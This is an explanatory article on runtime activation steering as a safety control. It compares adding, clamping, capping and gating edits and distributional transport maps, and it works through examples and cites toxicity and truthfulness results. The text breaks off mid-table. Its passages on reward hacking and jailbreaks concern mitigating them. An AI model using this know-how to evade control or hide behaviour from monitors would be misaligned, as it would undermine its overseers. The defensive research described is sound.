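# Adding, Clamping or Matching Distributions: How Runtime Edits to a Model's Activations Compare as Safety Controls

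## How a running model can be edited from inside

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have used it to make models more honest, reduce toxic language and keep chatbots behaving as usual when a conversation turns strange. The choice among the several kinds of edit matters for safety because an edit that suppresses a harmful behaviour may also damage the model's other abilities or fail on some inputs.

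### From text to activations

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how a transformer, the standard language model design, processes text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an ID number, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns that ID into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which modifies it with information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

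An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, according to *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026). A 500-token reply therefore involves 16,000 activations, and anyone editing the model has to choose which of them to change. The model cannot use later words when it computes a token's activation. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", where the activation for "bar" is the same in both sentences. An edit to one token's activation can therefore change later tokens but not earlier ones.

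Most steering work relies on the description of transformer layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. So a developer who adds a vector to the stream at layer 20 is doing what an ordinary layer does, and every later layer receives the altered sum. The edit stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove what earlier ones wrote.

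### Directions and projections

Steering depends on the observation that many traits people can name correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. A direction is a vector v of length one. The projection of an activation h onto v, written p, is their inner product, which is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Any activation is the sum of a part along the direction, which is p times v, and a part at right angles to it. If v represents a trait, p measures how strongly the trait is present.

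To see how a researcher finds such a direction, suppose each of a model's activations held only two numbers and the researcher wanted a direction for warmth. The researcher runs three warm replies and three cold ones through the model and gets one activation from each.

| Text | Activation | Projection p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm reply 1 | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Warm reply 2 | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| Warm reply 3 | (4, 7) | 8.0 |
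| Mean of warm replies | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Cold reply 1 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Cold reply 2 | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Cold reply 3 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Mean of cold replies | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

The warm mean minus the cold mean is (3, 4), and dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The first warm reply has a projection onto v of p = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0, and the table gives the rest. Every warm reply has a higher p than every cold one. A new text with the activation (2, 1) has p = 2.0, which places it among the cold replies. Adding 3 times v moves it to (3.8, 3.4) and raises p to 5.0, equal to the lowest value among the warm replies. The part of the activation at right angles to v stays unchanged at (0.8, −0.6).

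This is the difference-in-means method. The two sets of texts need not match one for one. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts the mean over a sample of training text from the mean over a target dataset. Matched pairs give tighter control, however. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions and appends either the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour or the letter of the opposite answer. The two prompts differ in a single token, so the subtraction cancels whatever the question is about.

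Any other regular difference between the two sets does not cancel. If the warm replies also happened to be longer, v would point partly towards length. Panickssery and colleagues also saw an unrelated difference in their data, where activations always separated by whether the appended letter was A or B, whatever the behaviour. They expected a useful dataset to show a second separation, by behaviour, and found that it emerged about a third of the way through the layers.

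Researchers disagree about how far traits can be treated as directions. Braun distinguishes a weak claim, that some traits are approximately directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all are, and judges the strong claim almost certainly false for transformers. The weak claim is supported by evidence that simple linear classifiers recover sentiment, truthfulness and refusal from activations, and that pushing along the directions they find changes the behaviour. But experiments with small networks found onion-like arrangements, in which different distances along one axis represent different things rather than more or less of the same thing. Directions for different traits are also seldom exactly at right angles, and where they overlap, editing one trait also changes the other. Braun cites the finding that steering a model towards positive sentiment makes it refuse fewer harmful requests.

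### Directions without labels

Difference-in-means finds directions only for traits that somebody has already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without being given any traits. An SAE is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. Its first half computes a strength for each of a very large number of features, and its second half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and sums the results. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength in use, so most features are at zero on any given token. People or other language models label the features afterwards from the texts on which they are active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had about 34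 million features, though some 65% of these were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Because the unexplained part of an activation can be substantial, Jørgensen and Hansen add it back in when they change a feature's strength.

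### Early history

Arithmetic on learned vectors is older than large language models. In 2013 word2vec represented each word as a vector, and researchers could subtract "man" from "king", add "woman" and get a vector close to "queen". Researchers later shifted the internal vectors of image generators along a direction for smiling. By 2022 Subramani and colleagues could steer a frozen language model with added vectors, but each new vector required its own optimisation run.

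In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition, a method that needs no optimisation. It runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the second set of activations from the first, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continues another text. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When a vector for weddings was added at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

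A direction computed from one pair of prompts is noisy. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues published in December 2023, averages over hundreds of pairs and adds the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tested it on seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On multiple-choice questions put to Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector raised the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour for six of the seven, but lowered it for sycophancy from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multiples of the vectors degraded the quality of free text, which limited how strongly they could be applied.

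In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE features, holding a chosen feature's strength at an artificial value. When they held a feature for code errors at three times its usual maximum, the model produced an error message for code that had no error. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real bug and gave the output that correct code would have produced. Holding a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge.

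### Runtime edits among other controls

A developer can also change a model's behaviour in other ways. Fine-tuning trains the weights further. A system prompt puts standing instructions before the user's text. Filters are separate classifiers that screen the model's input or output. A runtime edit acts between input and output, and only someone who runs the model and can access its internals can make one.

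Part of its appeal is speed. Panickssery and colleagues produced a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Both times are short, so the more useful property is probably that a developer can adjust or remove the edit without producing a new model. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) argues that this matters once a product is released. New jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, keep appearing, but most requests are harmless and frequent retraining makes the product unstable for its users. A system prompt is just as quick to change, but it has no setting for strength.

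A runtime edit can also respond to changes that begin inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation over many role-played characters from a model's mean activation in its default assistant role. They then tracked the projection of activations onto this direction through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models. The projection stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing help but drifted away in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI, though nobody was attempting a jailbreak. A prompt filter would find nothing to flag in a user's remark that their hands shook in a pottery class. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) argue that neither input nor output filters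 can detect shifts that arise independently of what the user types. That seems too strong for output filters, which can still catch a reply that is harmful on its face, though they will do worse with a plausible lie.

Runtime edits are not a replacement for prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. No activation method had a stronger effect than the paper's main prompting method without larger side effects overall. But edits and prompts can work together. In the Llama 2 13B tests, a system prompt raised the score for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93.

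### Three families of edit, four tests

A graded intervention changes activations by an adjustable amount and preserves the differences between inputs. The standard example is additive steering, which adds the same multiple of a direction to every activation, so that the activation's component along that direction, p, becomes p + s. A clamp sets p to the same value for every input. One-sided clamps act only when p passes a threshold; a cap sets a maximum and a floor sets a minimum. A distributional intervention makes the distribution of activations or outputs over many inputs match, or stay near, a target distribution, such as the one produced by well-behaved text.

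Four tests apply to all three methods. The most obvious is whether the edit changes the target behaviour, by how much, and whether the change appears in free writing as well as in multiple-choice answers.

Side effects are changes in any behaviour the edit did not target, including capability loss, which is a drop in performance on other tasks. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied how steering one behaviour affects others across 67 behaviours and three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering one behaviour could affect a second far more than steering the second affected the first. Testing an edited model on only a few benchmarks will miss many of these effects.

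An edit's reliability across contexts is hard to judge from its average effect. Braun notes that an edit with a good average effect often does nothing on some inputs and moves the behaviour the wrong way on others, called anti-steerable inputs. Results also depend on the operating point, meaning the choice of direction, layer, tokens and strength or threshold, and on the calibration data the developer used to set it. Raj therefore freezes the operating point before testing on fresh examples and does not choose another if the edit fails.

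Arithmetic alone guarantees in advance that a clamp will set p to the chosen value at the edited layer on every input, including untested ones. This does not guarantee that the model will behave as intended, because the direction is estimated from a finite set of texts and the later layers keep computing after the edit.

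## The mathematics of adding, clamping and capping

An edit along a single direction v changes only the activation's projection p onto v. To change p to a new value p′, the software adds (p′ − p) times v to the activation. The edits differ in the rule for choosing p′, and that rule determines which differences between inputs the later layers can still use.

### One formula for most edits

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an intervention as any function that edits activations in place while the model runs, and treats addition as the simplest kind. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) writes addition, the cap and the floor as rules for p. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. The table lists those three rules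 alongside the other common ones.

| Edit | New projection | Multiplier a | Constant b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition of s | p + s | 1 | s |
| Scaling by k | k·p | k | 0 |
| Clamp to c | c | 0 | c |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection across r | 2r − p | −1 | 2r |
| Cap at τ | min(p, τ) | 1 up to τ, 0 above it | 0 up to τ, τ above it |
| Floor at τ | max(p, τ) | 0 below τ, 1 from τ upwards | τ below τ, 0 from τ upwards |

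Ablation, the usual way to delete a direction, clamps the value along it to zero. A reflection moves each value to the same distance on the other side of a boundary r, so r + 2 becomes r − 2.

Every row fits the formula p → a·p + b. The constant b shifts all inputs together, while the multiplier a controls the differences between them. If two inputs have projections p₁ and p₂, the gap between them becomes a(p₁ − p₂), because b cancels. Addition (a = 1) keeps every gap, a clamp (a = 0) removes them all, and reflection (a = −1) keeps the size of each gap but reverses the order of the inputs. Caps and floors switch between a = 1 and a = 0 at the threshold. A transport map, which moves a whole distribution onto a target, may need a different multiplier at every value.

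A cap does nothing if its threshold τ lies above every value that occurs, and it acts as a clamp, setting every value to τ, if τ lies below them all. Meek and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 down to −16 on a direction for reward hacking, and lower thresholds had a stronger effect but caused a larger disturbance. Whether an edit is a cap or a floor also depends on which way the direction points, because a cap at τ along v is a floor at −τ along −v. Lu and colleagues' direction points towards the assistant role, so keeping a model in that role requires a floor, even though the technique is called activation capping.

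Addition is the only edit in the table that does not require measuring p. A developer who adds the same vector at every token could get the same result by building it into the layer as a constant. Ablation is linear, so it can also be written into the weights, as Meek and colleagues point out. A cap requires checking every token at run time.

Edits that measure p are also more sensitive to errors in the direction. Suppose the developer's estimate of v consists of 0.8 of the true direction plus 0.6 of an unrelated direction u. Adding s along the estimate raises the true projection by 0.8s on every input, so the developer can correct for the error by increasing s. Clamping along the estimate leaves the true projection at 0.36p − 0.48q + 0.8c, where q is the activation's projection onto u. Whatever the value of c, the true projection still varies between inputs, because about a third of the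 original differences in the trait remain and the projection now also depends on q.

### Four tokens

Suppose v represents a trait the developer wants less of, and four tokens have projections of 1, 3, 5 and 9.

| Edit | p = 1 | p = 3 | p = 5 | p = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add −3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Clamp to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cap at 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Floor at 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
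| Scale by one half | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Reflect across 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | −1 |

Addition shifts all four tokens by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. The last token is still 4 above the third, and its new value of 6 is higher than the second and third tokens were before the edit. A developer who needs every token below some limit therefore has to choose s for the highest token, which shifts the harmless tokens just as far.

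The clamp makes the four tokens indistinguishable along v. It also raises the first token from 1 to 2, which gives that token more of the unwanted trait. A clamp meant to suppress a trait has this effect on every input that starts below c.

The cap leaves the tokens at 1 and 3 unchanged. The gap between the second and third tokens shrinks from 2 to 1, and the gap between the third and fourth disappears. Later layers therefore lose the difference between high and very high values but keep the difference between low and high ones. The floor does the reverse and would suit a trait the developer wants more of. Reflecting every token would give the one with the least of the trait the most, so reflection makes sense only for tokens on the wrong side of the boundary. Restricted to those, it would give 1, 3, 3 and −1.

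Meek and colleagues give three reasons to expect a cap to do less damage than addition. Its changes are small, so the activation is less likely to leave the range the model normally works in. It changes few tokens, so if each change carries some risk of a side effect, the total risk over a long output is lower. And it limits the range of p, so there is less behaviour to understand. In the example, the cap moves the tokens by 6 in total, compared with 12 for either the addition or the clamp. But it moves the token at 9 by 5, whereas the addition moves it by 3. A cap's changes are small on average but largest on the tokens that prompted the edit, so the argument is weaker if the risk rises steeply with the size of a change. Meek and colleagues also acknowledge that narrowing the range of p might hurt performance over many generations, though they did not observe this.

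### Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature

Templeton and colleagues clamped SAE features rather than projections, and the arithmetic is slightly different. An SAE has one direction for reading a feature and another for writing it. In the notation of Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, the feature's strength is

f = σ(h·w_enc + b_enc)

where h is the activation, w_enc is the reading direction, b_enc is a learned offset and σ is a function that turns weak readings into zero. The rebuilt activation ĥ is the sum of every feature's strength times its writing direction, w_dec, and the rebuilding error is e = h − ĥ.

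Clamping the feature to c replaces f with c in that sum, so the rebuilt activation becomes ĥ + (c − f)·w_dec. The software then adds the error back:

h′ = ĥ + (c − f)·w_dec + e = h + (c − f)·w_dec

The error term restores what the SAE failed to capture, so the edit only moves the activation along w_dec. Without the error term, the model would continue from ĥ and lose that uncaptured part of every activation, even on tokens where f already equals c and the clamp should change nothing.

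The last formula replaces the projection p in an ordinary clamp with f, which comes from a different direction than w_dec and is exactly zero on most tokens. Where f is zero, the clamp adds c·w_dec, which is additive steering with s = c. If the clamp value is 10, two such tokens with projections of 1 and 3 onto w_dec go to 11 and 13, so the gap between them stays the same. The edit cancels the existing strength only on tokens where the feature is active. Since so few features are active on any one token, holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a high value was probably close to plain addition for most of the text.

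Clamping a feature to zero subtracts f·w_dec from the activations of tokens where the feature is active and leaves other tokens unchanged, so it behaves much like a cap. Developers can therefore expect an SAE clamp to be selective when it suppresses a feature but to change tokens indiscriminately when it promotes one.

Wu and colleagues instead steer by adding SAE features, and set the strength to a multiple of the largest value the feature reaches in a dataset. On tokens where the feature is off, this has the same effect as clamping it to that strength. On a token where f = 4, adding 10 raises it to 14, while clamping to 10 sets it to 10.

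### Gates that decide when to act

A cap uses the same direction to decide whether to act on each token and to make the edit, while a gate separates the decision from the edit. In conditional activation steering, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Meek and colleagues summarise, the software compares the prompt's activation with a condition direction. If the similarity crosses a threshold, it adds a fixed vector s for the whole generation. The rule is p → p + g·s, where g is 1 if the similarity crosses the threshold and 0 otherwise.

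The separate condition direction lets a developer express rules that a cap cannot. For example, applying an edit along a refusal direction only when a condition direction for weapons is active could make a model refuse requests about weapons while treating other requests as before. A cap or floor on the refusal direction alone does not test for the topic.

A gate that reads only the prompt cannot respond to a change that develops later in the reply. A developer could run the gate at every token, but a gated addition, unlike a cap, jumps at its threshold. With a threshold of 4 and a push of −3, the tokens at 1, 3, 5 and 9 would move to 1, 3, 2 and 6, which puts the token that started at 5 below the one that started at 3. A cap may give two tokens the same value, but it never reverses their order.

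Other methods adjust the strength s instead of switching it on or off. Meek and colleagues mention a feedback controller that resets s for each chunk of text based on earlier measurements. At any one token, this is still addition with a = 1.

The choice of tokens can also be fixed in advance. Bao and colleagues add a trained vector only to certain prompt tokens. The edit still affects the reply because the model attends to those tokens as it generates text. In their tests on ten concepts with Gemma 2 9B, editing the first two and last two prompt tokens scored 0.92 out of 2 for combining the concept with a relevant and fluent answer, while editing every token of the prompt and reply scored 0.86. These were the best scores from a search over training settings, so the small difference means little, but editing four tokens evidently worked about as well as editing all of them. Two developers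 who both report "adding a vector" may therefore be running very different interventions.

### Hard interventions, soft interventions and interventionals

The theory of causation divides edits into hard and soft interventions. In a causal model, each variable has a mechanism, a function that computes it from other variables. In a language model, the mechanism for an activation is the computation in the layers before it. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant. A soft intervention replaces it with another function, which may still vary with the input. Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, treat hard interventions as the special case in which the new function is constant. They also require the new function to use no inputs that the old one lacked.

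*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) adds a broader class called interventionals, which are rules that take the old mechanism and return a new one. In the paper's example, Y is true when X is greater than 5. A hard intervention could set Y to true regardless of X, a soft intervention could make Y true when X is at most 5, and an interventional could negate whatever Y's mechanism produces. Here the interventional gives the same result as the soft intervention, but it would give a different result if Y had a different mechanism.

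Addition is an interventional because it takes whatever p the model computes and adds s. Scaling, reflection and capping are also interventionals, since each calculates the new projection from the old one. In any particular model, the result is also a soft intervention, because the new p is a function of the same inputs as before. A gate may fall outside Massidda and colleagues' definition, because it can make p depend directly on a condition that had no direct link to it before.

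A clamp is a hard intervention on p but not on the whole activation, because the part orthogonal to v keeps its old mechanism. Geiger and colleagues show that if a one-to-one translation re-expresses the original variables as new ones, such as projections, then a hard intervention on a new variable corresponds to an interventional on the originals. Their example is a rule that fixes one digit of a number and leaves the others unchanged. For SAE features the correspondence is only approximate, because the reconstruction error is never zero in practice.

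Whether an intervention is hard or soft therefore depends on the variable as well as the edit. Massidda and colleagues give an example in which the original variable is an integer and the simplified model records only whether it is even. Doubling the integer is a soft intervention on the original variable because the result still varies, but it is a hard one in the simplified model because the result is always even. Similarly, a clamp fixes p, but it fixes a trait such as honesty or refusal only to the extent that p captures that trait.

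The classification helps developers predict what happens when they stack edits. A later hard intervention overrides an earlier one on the same variable, so a clamp to 2 followed by a clamp to 5 gives 5. Additions accumulate, so adding −3 twice shifts the value by −6. With two caps, the lower one sets the limit in either order, because a cap at 6 doesn't raise a value already capped at 4. If one team applies a clamp after another team's addition, along the same direction and at the same place in the model, the addition has no effect on p.

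Geiger and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a successful edit. To learn how a model works, researchers usually replace an activation with the value it takes on a different input, which is called an interchange intervention. If this changes the output as predicted, they have both an explanation and a way to control the model. Steering can change the output without providing an explanation, because it may push on a part of the activation that has the same value for every natural input, which the model never uses to tell inputs apart.

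### Every clamp as a dose

Deleting part of a model often has less effect than expected, because later components appear to make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It matters for safety because a clamp on an unwanted trait might trigger the same response. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that most of this compensation comes from later components that were already counteracting the signal, rather than from a reaction to the edit. In their account, these components counteract the signal less when an edit weakens it.

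They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read a factual statement and answered whether it was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. For each model, they analyzed only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict as the average score the model gave to the right answer words minus the average for the wrong ones.

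Ahmad and colleagues first looked for the components that carry the verdict. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core. Setting the core to its value on the partner statement removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect, depending on the model.

They then put every possible clamp of the core on one scale. For a given statement, let m be the midpoint between the core neuron's values on the two partners, and let Δ be its value on the partner minus its value on this statement. Clamping the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

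λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the model unedited. A dose of 0 sets the neuron to the midpoint between its values for the two answers, where it carries no information about the answer. A dose of −1 sets it to its value for the opposite answer.

Suppose the neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Clamping the neuron to zero, the standard way of deleting it, gives the true statement a dose of −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as a complete reversal. The false statement gets a dose of +2, so the deletion strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Only a clamp to 4 is neutral for this pair. Clamping to the average over a dataset is neutral on average, but in the experiments doses for individual pairs reached a magnitude of 5.1 because some pairs had a very small Δ. An experimenter who picks one clamp value therefore doesn't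 control the dose, which varies from input to input.

### How later components respond

Ahmad and colleagues held the core at a given dose and measured how much individual later components, which they call directions, contributed to the verdict score. Most of these components are single neurons, each of which writes a fixed vector into the residual stream. For each component, they replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the score fell. They held the partner's core at the same dose, measured from the partner's side of the midpoint. Both runs in each comparison contained the edited core, so the core's direct effect on the score cancelled out.

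Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions of most components followed a straight line, which the paper calls the affine law:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here E is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, own is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, with own = 1 and γ = −2, it contributes −1 in the unedited model, +1 when the core is neutral and +3 when the core is reversed. Someone who compared only the unedited model with a deletion would think a backup had switched on. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and loses influence as that signal weakens.

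Sixty-eight of the 81 later components tested across the four models had a slope reliably different from zero, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the remaining 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The proportion of counterweights may not hold for models in general, because the researchers had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

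A straight line is easy to fit to a few points, so doses left out of the fit provide better evidence. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of a component's range of response, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model family. This is evidence against a backup that stays inactive until the signal falls below some level, which would have produced a flat stretch and then a rise. It does not rule out a gentle curve, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge.

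Two further checks suggest that the coupling belongs to the model rather than the experiment. First, the alignment between the vector the core writes and the vectors a later component reads, computed from the weights alone, predicted the sizes of the slopes but not their signs. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Second, the law was tested in the much smaller GPT-2 Small, on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Seven of the ten components that the edit could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

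Rescaling is another, simpler explanation for self-repair, but it accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues audited. Models rescale an activation before each layer uses it, so removing one part makes the others relatively larger.

### What a clamp leaves for later layers

By definition, a constant clamp gives every later component the same signal from the clamped source, whatever the right answer is. If the neuron with values of 6 and 2 is clamped to 4, its value is 4 for both statements and no longer distinguishes them. Ahmad and colleagues derive a further result from their linear model, but did not test it separately. A constant clamp can remove the part of a component's contribution that distinguishes the answers, and can shift the part the answers have in common. It cannot reverse the distinction or create a new one, because that would require different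 values for different inputs.

Their list of constant clamps includes "fixed-strength steering", but the term "constant clamp" fits only methods that set a value, not those that add to it. Adding −3 to the same neuron changes its values from 6 and 2 to 3 and −1, which preserves the gap of 4 that separates the answers. Capping the neuron at 4 gives 4 and 2, which halves the gap.

A clamp used as a safety control removes information, which has both a benefit and a drawback. If later layers use a signal in p to produce a harmful behaviour on certain inputs, the clamp cuts that connection on all of them, including inputs nobody tested. But later layers may also use the same signal for something useful. A model that relies on p to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones can no longer do so through p, and will tend to treat the two alike. A cap set above the harmless range keeps more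 of the distinction, and addition keeps all of it.

The clamp also leaves other routes unchanged. In the Llama model, the total verdict score was 7.78 before the edit and 3.67 after the edit set the core to the value for the opposite answer. Nearly half of the score remained, even though this edit is stronger than neutralising the core, because other components also carried information about the statement. Counterweights, the components that oppose a signal, reduce the clamp's effect further. They weaken when the clamp weakens the signal, so behaviour changes less than the change in p would suggest. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that something similar may explain why models partly recover after researchers ablate a refusal direction, but they have not tested this.

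If the law held for steering directions, a developer could measure the counterweights beforehand and allow for them. The evidence so far covers only a one-word verdict at a single position, with clamps on individual neurons, and longer generated text may behave differently. The law also holds only for doses between −1 and +1, the core's natural range. Beyond a complete reversal, the responses level off and no longer follow the straight line. Many steering experiments deliberately go outside the natural range. Templeton and colleagues, for example, held features at several times their maximum. Even within that range, some components might be inactive in the unedited model and become active only after an edit. Ahmad and colleagues do not rule this out, and measurements on the unedited model would not reveal it.

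## Matching a whole distribution of activations or outputs

Transport methods use data to determine how much of the difference between inputs to keep along a direction, whereas clamping removes all of it and addition preserves it. The developer collects activations from text that shows an unwanted trait and from text that does not, then looks for a function that gives the first set the same distribution as the second.

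Researchers also describe two other designs in terms of distributions. Bernoulli steering randomly chooses at each token whether to add a vector, so the edit varies but has no target distribution. KL-constrained steering limits how far an edit can move the model's next-token probabilities from those of the unedited model. The reference is therefore whatever the unedited model tends to write, rather than a sample of good text.

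### The transport map in one dimension

Suppose a developer measures the projection p on many tokens of toxic text (the source) and many tokens of harmless text (the target). Of the many functions that would turn the source values into the target values, optimal transport picks the one that moves them least, usually measured by the sum of squared distances. In one dimension, this function keeps the values in order. For example, moving 3 to 1 and 7 to 3 gives a sum of 4 + 16 = 20, while moving 3 to 3 and 7 to 1 produces the same two values with a sum of 0 + 36 = 36. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) starts from the general form of this rule, which finds the rank of p in the source distribution and returns the target value with the same rank.

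If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the rank of a value depends only on how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. Call the source mean μs and its standard deviation, or spread, σs. Then p lies z = (p − μs)/σs spreads from the source mean. The target value with the same rank lies z target spreads from the target mean, at μt + σt·z. Substituting for z gives the transport map:

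T(p) = μt + (σt/σs)(p − μs)

This map is another case of the formula a·p + b, with a = σt/σs. When the spreads are equal, a is 1 and the map becomes p + (μt − μs), which just adds the difference in means. As the target spread shrinks towards zero, a also approaches zero and the map approaches a clamp to μt.

Take a source with mean 5 and spread 2 and a target with mean 2 and spread 1.

| Edit | p = 1 | p = 3 | p = 5 | p = 9 | p = 11 |
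| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add −3 (difference in means) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Transport map | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Clamp to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Addition corrects the mean but leaves the spread at 2, so the token that started at 9 ends up four target spreads above the target mean. The transport map halves each token's distance from the mean, so the same token ends up two target spreads above the target mean, matching its relative position in the source. But the map imposes no maximum, so a token at 11 goes to 5, and one that started above 11 would end up above 5.

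The map also treats every token as if it came from the source. On harmless text, which already has the target mean of 2, it lowers the mean to 0.5 and halves the spread. A developer who can't tell in advance which requests will lead to toxic text has to accept this distortion or add a gate.

### Linear-AcT and its range check

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues built Linear-AcT on this idea in 2024. The method treats each coordinate (each of the thousands of numbers in an activation) as a separate one-dimensional problem rather than using a direction v.

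To fit the maps, the method runs source and target sentences through the model, typically hundreds of each, and averages each activation coordinate over the tokens of each sentence. For each coordinate, it sorts the source and target values, pairs them by rank and fits a straight line through the pairs. If the two distributions have the same shape, the slope is σt/σs, the ratio of the target standard deviation to the source standard deviation. Because an edit at one layer changes what later layers receive, the method fits the first layer and reruns the model with that edit in place before fitting the next. A strength parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value p moves toward its mapped value T(p), giving (1 − λ)p + λT(p).

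When the aim is to remove a trait, Linear-AcT changes only values within the range of the source data, because a line fitted to a few hundred points is least reliable at the extremes. Suppose the highest source value in the example was 10. The map would change 10 to 4.5 but leave 11 as it is. This is a drawback in a safety control, because the most extreme activations pass through unchanged.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. They also tested Mean-AcT, the same procedure with the slope fixed at 1, which makes it addition at every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, a classifier flagged 4.17% of continuations as toxic without an edit, 0.56% with Linear-AcT and 0.54% with Mean-AcT. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 5.80%, 1.35% and 1.38%. Matching the spread as well as the mean therefore made no measurable difference to toxicity. On TruthfulQA,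 a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, Linear-AcT raised Gemma's accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0%, and Mean-AcT raised it to 25.1%. The gap between the two methods was smaller on Llama.

Matching the spread may help more with choosing the strength. When the researchers used the maps to make Gemma write about seven chosen concepts, Linear-AcT worked best at about λ = 1, the value the theory recommends. At that strength, a median of 87% of sentences contained the concept. Mean-AcT worked best at about 2.5, which a developer could find only by searching.

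### Fitting all layers together

Linear-AcT fits each layer without accounting for how the edit affects later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with a joint fit called LinEAS. LinEAS applies an adjustable linear function to each coordinate at every chosen layer, then runs the source text through the edited model and the target text through the original one. At each layer, it sorts both sets of values for each coordinate and adds up the squared gaps between values of equal rank. Training adjusts all the functions together to reduce the total over all layers, so it penalizes early edits that widen the gaps at later layers.

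They fitted both methods on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and tested them on four models. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies to 2,546 prompts from a particularly difficult test set.

| Model | No edit | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.4 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
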